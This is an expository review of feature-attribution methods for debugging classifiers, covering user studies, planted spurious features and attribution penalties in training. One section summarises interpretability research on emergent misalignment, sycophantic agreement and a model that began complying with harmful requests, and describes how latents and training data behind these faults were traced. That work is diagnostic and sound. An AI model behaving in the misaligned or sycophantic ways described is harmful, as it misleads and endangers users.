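Many developers now build a small classifier on top of a foundation model instead of training one from scratch. Somebody else has trained the foundation model on a huge collection of images, and the classifier uses its representation of each image, which is a list of numbers. A shortcut in the foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it. Such a shortcut is also harder to find, because a representation has no score for a label like "horse" that an attribution method could divide among the pixels.

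In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) get around this by explaining why a model represents two images as similar. They calculate similarity by multiplying the two images' lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. They then use BiLRP, an extension of LRP, to divide the total among pairs of patches, one from each image. They applied this method to PubMedCLIP, which learned by matching medical images to their captions. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images.

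A classifier built on PubMedCLIP shows the consequences. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative images, but its performance varied by source. It correctly classified every image from the large US collection, all of them negative, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 negative images from the public collection that also supplied the positives. Those images were more likely to resemble the positive ones in everything except the disease. A developer who knew where each image came from could also have found this problem by comparing accuracy by source, whereas BiLRP revealed it without the sources or the labels.

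The ordinary version of CLIP, trained on photographs and captions from the internet, had the same flaw. It represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every photograph in a test with eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on two other foundation models, which were trained without captions, barely changed. Kauffmann and colleagues attributed the flaw more to the training task than to the data, since printed text helps greatly to match an image to its caption. Switching off the parts of an early layer that responded most to text brought the accuracy back to 85.0%.

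Their other example shows that a heat map can look right even when the model is flawed. A simple model for factory inspection flagged a product as defective if its photograph was too far from photographs of good ones. The pixel-level map mostly highlighted the real defects, with some unexplained relevance in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then recomputed the scores with frequencies as the features, which separated fine grain from broad shapes, and found that the background relevance came mostly from fine grain. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths the grain away, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. A pixel map alone could not have shown the cause clearly, because the fault wasn't in any particular place.

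### Language models and internal features

The words in a prompt may not explain a language model's error, because the same prompt can produce a good answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. Some researchers still attribute errors to prompt tokens, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* did in 2026, but others now compute attribution scores for features inside the model.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how they do this at OpenAI. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. These directions in activation space are called latents, and researchers can often interpret a latent from the texts that activate it most. The autoencoders in this work typically have about two million latents.

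The method is gradient times difference from the baseline, applied to latents instead of inputs. For the latent with direction d, at one token of the prompt, the score is

δ = −(g · d) · ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation at that token, and the baseline ā is its average over many prompts. The gradient g shows how the loss changes with the activation. The formula has a minus sign because the loss is lower when the completion is more probable. A high score means that setting the latent to its average would make the completion less likely. Measuring this directly would take one run of the model per latent, or about two million runs, while the formula estimates all the scores from one gradient. Like all gradient methods, the formula is weak where the output is flat, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge.

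One study computed attribution scores for the latents of a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had then started to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and subtracted the scores for the good answer from those for the bad one. They could average the results over tokens and prompts because a latent means the same thing in every prompt. Scores for words are much harder to average usefully, because the fifth word of one prompt is unrelated to the fifth word of another.

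As with the horse tag, the ranking only identified possible causes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 latents by steering, which means pushing the activations along a latent's direction while the model writes. They weakened each latent in the misbehaving model and strengthened it in a well-behaved one, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag and pasted it onto a car. Another language model, GPT-5, graded the answers. Many of the latents changed the amount of misbehaviour more than random latents usually did. They also did better than 100 latents chosen because their activations differed most between the two models, the approach that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had used earlier.

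A second experiment studied a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both experiments. Texts that activated it were mostly heated political arguments, and strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other latent tested. This shows that one latent can cause both faults, which is surprising and useful, but it is weaker evidence that the latent did cause them in the original answers, because strengthening a latent can push a model into states it would rarely reach by itself. Attribution also gives no score to a cause that the autoencoder has no latent for.

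The two kinds of steering sometimes give different results. In follow-up work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at latents that had become less active in misaligned models. Strengthening some of them restored good behaviour, but weakening many of the most effective ones did little to make the original model misbehave. A developer who looked only for latents that had become more active would have missed them.

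Finding the latent doesn't show which training examples caused the problem. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a language model, OLMo 2 7B. After training on people's preferences between answers, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Goodfire used probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to identify the training examples responsible. It reports that removing them and retraining the model significantly reduced the harmful behaviour.

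## Experiments on whether attributions help people find errors

Specialists found the horse tag and the X-ray markers while looking for faults. Developers who study heat maps and miss a fault don't know there is a failure to report, so published successes can't show how often attributions help. To measure that, researchers can plant a known flaw in a model, show the model to some people with attributions and to others without, and compare how many in each group notice the flaw.

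### Wolves and huskies

In the best-known experiment, from the paper that introduced LIME, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

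The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students wrote down whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

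That is a large change, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. Everyone saw the photographs without explanations first, so some students may have noticed the snow by looking a second time. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that the study showed no group uninformative heat maps, which would have tested whether any map makes people look harder. The two wrong answers also revealed the flaw, and nearly half of the students mentioned the snow before they saw an explanation. Finally, the students judged only a bad classifier. A student who distrusted every model after seeing an explanation would have done perfectly, so the study can't show whether explanations help people tell a flawed model from a sound one.

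Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Crowd workers, 100 for each type of explanation, compared two newsgroup classifiers, one trained on the original posts and the other on posts with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on the newsgroup test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Most workers correctly chose the second, while a developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the first. But a word like "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion, and a developer rarely has a cleaned model to compare with her own.

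### Four kinds of bug

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested a wider range of bugs. They grouped bugs by whether the fault lies in the training data, the model's weights or the input at the time of use. They created four bugs and checked whether attribution maps reflected them, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

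| Bug | How they created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background (data) | Put all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest | The maps marked the background, with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 to the expected map |
| Wrong labels (data) | Flipped 10% of the training labels | A mislabelled image's map looked much the same as if its label had been right (0.73 to 0.99) |
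| Reset weights (model) | Replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer | Guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly reacted to changes in the top layers |
| Unfamiliar input (use) | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Many maps looked similar to those from the right network, although most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

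Attributions therefore did best on the spurious background. They failed on wrong labels because a network can learn to classify one particular dog as a bird from the dog's own pixels, so a map that highlights the dog gives no sign that the label is wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs with a model's predictions and attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. Four of the five models had bugs. The model with spurious backgrounds was trained on photographs that paired each breed with its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and the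 testers saw photographs with the same pairings.

The testers rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predictions were wrong. The predictions were a clearer clue than in the earlier test because the researchers had randomised all the training labels instead of flipping 10%. The model with spurious backgrounds probably classified most of these photographs correctly, so testers could learn little about the fault from its predictions. Its median rating was 2 with either the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For each method, most testers said the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

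Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from attributions. The average ratings support a milder conclusion for two of the methods. Between the sound model and the one with spurious backgrounds, the average fell from 3.88 to 2.35 with the gradient and from 3.77 to 1.98 with SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients, the flawed model scored slightly higher (3.05) than the sound one (2.81). The experiment had no group without attributions, so the maps may not explain the falls. A tester could have become suspicious just from seeing every beagle in a canyon. Testers could also judge for themselves whether the labels were right, and people might rely more on the maps in a field they know nothing about.

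### Known and unknown spurious features

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can look for the tag in the heat maps. Discovering a spurious feature that nobody has thought of is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a tag in the X-rays.

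The researchers planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each signal always went with one class. To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model's prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

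They then used three measures, all based on the same visual similarity:

- Known signal: how closely the flawed model's map for an image with the signal matches a map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern: how closely the flawed model's map for an image *without* the signal matches a sound model's map. A high value is bad, because the developer gets no warning.
- False alarm: how closely a sound model's map for an image with the signal matches the flawed model's map. A high value is bad, because the sound model looks flawed.

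The results for hand X-rays were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was in the image, but none reliably revealed the blur. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but was also the most likely to raise a false alarm, which fits the earlier finding that it tends to outline whatever is in the image.

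The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown tag. On their own scale, though, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for flawed and sound models. That difference is little help to a developer who has only one model and no sound one to compare it with. But the measure is based on the assumption that she never opens an image with the tag. If a fifth of the images in a class had one, as with the horse photographs, she would soon see it, though she could easily miss a rarer mark.

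The study also tested two other types of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them but struggled with the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the hand, the flawed and sound models looked alike. The second, Koh and Liang's method, ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. With a flawed model, more of the top-ranked images contained the signal, but only if the image being explained did too.

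Knowing what to look for changes the outcome because each tool requires the developer to make choices. For an attribution map, she has to choose an image that contains the signal and explain the class associated with it. For TCAV, she has to think of the concept, and for the ranking, she has to choose a suitable test image. She can make all these choices correctly if she already suspects the tag, but otherwise only by luck.

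In a second user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Adebayo and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
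| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, and left the rating of the sound model at 4. In practice, that hesitation might be enough to prompt a closer check. The influential training images made people equally unsure about both models.

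### Checking and predicting a model's answers

Developers also need to spot individual wrong answers. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most people also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label
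- a map from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The researchers had altered the pixels in the remaining third to make it fail. On general photographs, people correctly judged whether the label was right 72.4% of the time with no aid, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar training photographs. On dog breeds, which most people know less well, they were correct 61.7% of the time with no aid, 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 57.2% with similar training photographs and 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation.

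Heat maps did better on general photographs when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered ones and weighted the others by how common they are. People with heat maps reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence. But the map made without using the classifier also improved accuracy, so part of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object instead of explaining the classifier.

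Colin and colleagues tested whether people could learn how a classifier behaves. They had 1,150 crowd workers study photographs along with the classifier's answers. Some workers also saw attribution maps, some saw maps that did not depend on the classifier, and some saw no maps. All of them then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs without seeing any maps.

With wolves and huskies, workers in the last round correctly predicted 63% of the classifier's answers without maps, 61% with uninformative maps, 78% with SmoothGrad and 84% with Grad-CAM. LIME's original result held in this stricter experiment, at least for other attribution methods and a flaw that is easy to see. On leaves, which non-experts find hard to tell apart, attribution maps raised accuracy from 79% to between 80% and 86%. On general photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, no method improved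 accuracy over having no map when Colin and colleagues combined the rounds. Maps helped most where one visible feature explained most of the answers, but a well-trained general classifier probably fails for many different reasons.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates these experiments and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because the uninformative maps lowered the overall score by 5–6% in two tasks but raised it by 2% in the leaf task.

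### Recent studies and tests without people

Many recent user studies don't ask anyone to find an error. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heat maps and named the object the model was focusing on. A map can do well in both studies without exposing a fault. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that most research on incorrect explanations has measured trust instead of understanding. It also cites a comparison of three saliency methods in which the best method depended on whether they were judged by people's ratings, people's performance on tasks or automatic measures.

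Other papers test whether a method marks a planted flaw and assume that people would then notice it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of emotional speech so that a classifier learned to rely on the coughs. The explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, and the paper claims that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. But in the paper's example, a classifier trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a developer would have to judge how much importance indicates a problem.

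In a similar debugging experiment, He and colleagues pasted aeroplanes onto coasts and cats into bedrooms, then trained a network on the resulting images. When they swapped the backgrounds, the network's answer followed the background in about 65% of images and the object in the rest. A combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients closely matched a mask that marked only the background (0.81), while Integrated Gradients alone did not (0.25). The combination had also done better in their faithfulness tests, so they conclude that such tests can help developers choose a method for debugging. But the mask is too strict because the network's answer followed the object in about a third of the swapped images, so Integrated Gradients was not clearly wrong to mark both the aeroplane and the sky. The experiment also had no participants, so it doesn't show which map would have helped a person more.

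### Would expert developers do better?

The crowd workers in the study by Colin and colleagues spent five to eight minutes on the task, whereas a developer debugging a model may work with the same data for months. A developer can also choose which images to explain, edit them and run the model again, as the teams behind the horse and X-ray studies did, while the people in the experiments above could mostly only look at what they were shown. A tester who gives a flawed model a 3 because its maps seem odd has failed to reject it, but a developer with the same doubt could settle it in minutes by removing the background from the images.

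The experiments therefore don't prove that attributions are useless for debugging, but there is little direct evidence that experts do better. Most of the 54 dog-breed testers had experience with machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 AI experts, who found similar training photographs significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts worked with a model that explained its predictions through concepts. They were right 81.7% of the time with added saliency maps and 75% without, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). Letting participants intervene on the model's concepts made no statistically significant difference either (p = 0.46).

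In a fair test, two groups of developers would get the same faulty model and the same tools for editing inputs, but only one group would get attributions. Without this comparison, the published successes show that experts can find errors with attributions, but not that they would have missed those errors otherwise.

### Other ways to find errors

Koh and Liang's method looks more promising than attributions for finding mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues used it to rank training images by how strongly each one influenced the model's prediction for that same image. To find a given mislabelled image, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set, compared with about half when searching in random order. They warn that this was only a first test, on 50 images.

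To find spurious features, a developer can group the test cases by a property such as hospital, background or age and look for groups with high error rates, as with the X-ray sources in the PubMedCLIP case. Unlike a heat map, an error rate shows how much harm a fault does, and this method also works when the spurious feature is blur.

But a subgroup search needs correct labels, a record of the relevant property and cases where relying on the spurious feature would give the wrong answer. The network trained by He and colleagues was 97% accurate on aeroplanes at the coast and cats in bedrooms. If the test set contained only such images, grouping them by background would not reveal the problem, because the network does well on both backgrounds. A heat map that marks the sky around an aeroplane could still make a developer suspicious. She could then collect or create a few images of aeroplanes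 in bedrooms and count the errors.

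## Penalising wrong attributions during training

If a developer finds that her X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag and she has no better images to train on, she can mark the tag in the images she has and retrain the network with a penalty for attribution scores on the marked pixels. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training data. The penalty is added to the loss, so a network that relies on the tag has a higher loss than one that gives the same answers without it.

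### The loss function

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, apply the penalty to the gradient. Their loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- The first sum is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class.
- The second sum is the penalty for wrong reasons. Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i should not matter in example n and 0 otherwise, so only the gradients of marked features count.
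- The third sum is ordinary regularisation, which keeps the network's weights θ small.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be. The marks can differ from image to image, which is useful when a tag's position varies. Unmarked images add nothing to the second sum.

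λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, and if those images have the same tags, the most accurate network may be the one that uses them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two sums are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a much larger value the network did no better than guessing.

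### A disease sign and a hospital tag

The penalty can help when the training data alone cannot. Suppose every ill patient in the training set has both a disease sign and a hospital tag, and no healthy patient has either. The model's output is w₁ · sign + w₂ · tag, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the output should be 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

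Ordinary regularisation of strength 1 adds w₁² + w₂² to the loss. If the weights must sum to 1, this is smallest when both are 0.5. The gradient of the output with respect to the tag is w₂, so an extra penalty of strength 8 on its square adds 8w₂². The total, w₁² + 9w₂², is smallest when w₁ is nine times w₂, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Patient | Output without the penalty | Output with the penalty |
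|---|---|---|
| Ill, with tag | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, without tag | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Healthy, with tag | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Healthy, without tag | 0 | 0 |

The two models are equally accurate on the training data, which contain only the first and last kinds of patient. A penalty of strength λ leaves the tag with a weight of 1/(2 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. If the developer marked the disease sign by mistake, the sign would have a weight of 0.1 and the tag 0.9, and the penalty would make the model worse.

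With a table like this, she could delete the tag's column, but in an image she would have to paint over the tag. If the painted rectangle appeared only in images of ill patients, the model could use it as a clue just as well as the tag.

### Tests with planted features

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked and attributions to them were penalised, it matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

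They also joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to tell the two classes apart. The accuracy of a network trained without a penalty fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network penalised for using those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

Someone usually has to mark the features by hand, but not for every example. In one experiment, two different rules could classify a set of tiny coloured images. Marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the set, was enough to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some marked examples.

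Ross and colleagues also offer a procedure for developers who don't know which features to mark. The developer trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another network that avoids them, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the squares.

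### Penalties on other attribution scores

A penalty on gradients can be zero even when the network relies on the feature being penalised. Suppose a network's output is 3t² − 2t³, where t is 1 if the image has the tag and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient with respect to t is 6t − 6t², which is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, even though adding the tag raises the output from 0 to 1.

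*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* closes this loophole by penalising expected gradients instead:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here x′ is a random baseline from the training data and α is a random point on the path. In the example above, the gradient averages 1 along the path from an image without the tag to one with it, so the tag gets the full score. Computing accurate scores at every training step would be slow, since training with Integrated Gradients can take up to 30 times as long as normal. The paper finds that one baseline and one point per example are enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

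The paper also uses attribution priors, which penalise patterns in the scores instead of particular features. One prior favours similar scores for neighbouring pixels. On a standard set of small photographs, it more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%. Another prior favours similar scores for genes that work together, and it improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. The improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the map of related genes with a random one, so it came from the biological knowledge. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave no significant improvement.

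Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, use contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of features through the network. At each layer it splits the result into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder γ. The penalty is

λ Σ |β − target|

where the target is usually zero. Because β covers a whole group, the developer can treat a combination of features differently from its members. Rieger and colleagues used this on digits that each had their own colour in training but inverted colours in the test. One pixel is enough to reveal a colour but not a shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. The table compares test accuracy on these digits and on the ones with grey squares.

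| Spurious feature | No penalty | Gradient | Expected gradients | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Colour of the digit | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

All three penalties stopped the network from relying on the square, which sits in a corner away from the digit. None solved the colour problem, where the spurious feature covers the same pixels as the real one. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, and expected gradients reached that level only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

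### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Rieger and colleagues also tested their penalty on a spurious feature in real data. They used a public collection of 19,372 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign lesion photographs show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

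A program marked the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into regions and selecting those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule could go wrong on darker skin. The researchers then retrained only the last layers of a network already trained on ordinary photographs, with a target of zero attribution for the patches.

The results are reported as AUC and F1 instead of accuracy, because a network that classified every lesion as benign would be right 89% of the time. F1 is high only if the network finds most of the malignant lesions and mislabels few benign ones as malignant.

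| Training | AUC, photographs without patches | F1, photographs without patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched photographs left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The contextual decomposition penalty gave the best results. However, leaving the patched photographs out of training, which requires no attributions, achieved at least half of the improvement on every measure except the AUC for all photographs. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because of its settings, since limited memory kept the researchers from trying many.

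The test also cannot detect the most dangerous error, which is to call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it. The collection has no photographs of cancers with patches. Heat maps suggest that the penalised network ignored the patches, but pasting patches onto photographs of malignant lesions would have tested this more directly.

The penalty did not stop the network from using features that nobody had marked. By a rough count, 13% of the malignant photographs and 5% of the benign ones show a ruler, and the networks trained with and without the penalty both used rulers as a cue.

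### Costs and loopholes

Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If the loss itself contains a gradient, this means computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes more time and memory and works only if every part of the network can be differentiated twice. Contextual decomposition avoids this because its scores come from the forward pass.

In practice, contextual decomposition doesn't clearly take less computation. On the digits with grey squares, Rieger and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds for one round of training without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty, 17.1 with contextual decomposition and 17.8 with expected gradients. They call expected gradients too slow for the skin photographs, but *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* disputes this. It reports that expected gradients were faster than contextual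 decomposition and used less memory when the whole network was trained on those photographs. Contextual decomposition had seemed fast because Rieger and colleagues froze most of the network and computed part of the scores in advance. That shortcut is still useful to a developer who wants to retrain only the last layers.

A network can also keep the penalty low by relying on another feature that identifies the hospital. Suppose the tagged X-rays in the small example are also slightly darker than the others. Without a penalty, the sign, the tag and the darkness each get a weight of one third. A penalty of strength 8 on the tag changes the weights to 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. The tag's attribution score is close to zero, but the output for an ill patient from another hospital, whose X-ray has neither the tag nor the darkness, rises only from 0.33 to 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5, the model still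 classifies her as healthy.

### Better maps without better predictions

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks whose attributions fall on the right part of the image also do better on new data. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the ill patients came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. They did the same for pneumonia, using the direction of the X-ray beam instead of the collection.

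For each task they had masks of the relevant area: a circle that excluded the edges of the image for hearts, and boxes around the affected regions for pneumonia. They compared five ways of using the masks:

- masked training, which scrambles the pixels outside the mask
- activation matching, which penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the scrambled and the full image
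- adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell from the activations whether the image was scrambled, and the classifier learns to prevent this
- the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' outputs.

The table gives the AUC on the test images and the overlap between the mask and the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest. An overlap of 1 would be perfect.

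| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods improved predictions, but the overlap did not reliably show which ones. For pneumonia, activation matching raised the AUC most while its overlap fell, and GradMask had one of the highest overlaps but ranked patients no better than chance. On heart images where the collection did not predict the disease, GradMask improved the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 and left the AUC almost unchanged (0.93 and 0.94). Some methods made predictions worse when there was no shortcut to remove. For example, activation matching lowered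 the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may be a misleading way to diagnose poor generalisation. The pneumonia overlaps are weak evidence for this, because they are all so close to zero that the differences between them mean little. The heart mask is also crude, because even inside the circle a network can find differences between the collections. The improvements in AUC may be optimistic, because Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings on images in which the shortcut was already reversed. A developer who had such images could simply train on them.

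A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to the annotations it uses. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined systems trained to rely on the relevant regions of a picture when answering questions about it. The paper traced the gains in accuracy to a general regularising effect, and a simple scheme without annotations did about as well. Any claim for an attribution penalty ought to include a control that would expose this effect by replacing the annotations with random ones, like the random gene map in the leukaemia experiment.

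### Training fixes without attributions

Other methods sort the training examples into groups by class and spurious feature. The X-ray data would have four groups: ill with the tag, ill without it, healthy with it and healthy without it. Researchers judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst. Three are especially common:

- Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with a large loss.
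- Just Train Twice trains one network, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again.
- Last-layer retraining, also called Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps the finished network but fits its last layer again on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

Last-layer retraining takes the least compute of these approaches. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), it is just a logistic regression on the features the network has already learned. It assumes that ordinary training learns both the real and the spurious features, but that the last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that the other approaches can change the whole network.

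*SAGE* (2026) compares these methods on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds pairs land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, also for retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% |
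| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice | None | not reported | 40.6% |

For comparison, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives more weight to training images estimated to belong to rare groups. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of the Waterbirds dataset from 57.3% with ordinary training to 80.8%. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but giving extra weight to an ordinary image does little harm. The result comes from one dataset and a single training run.

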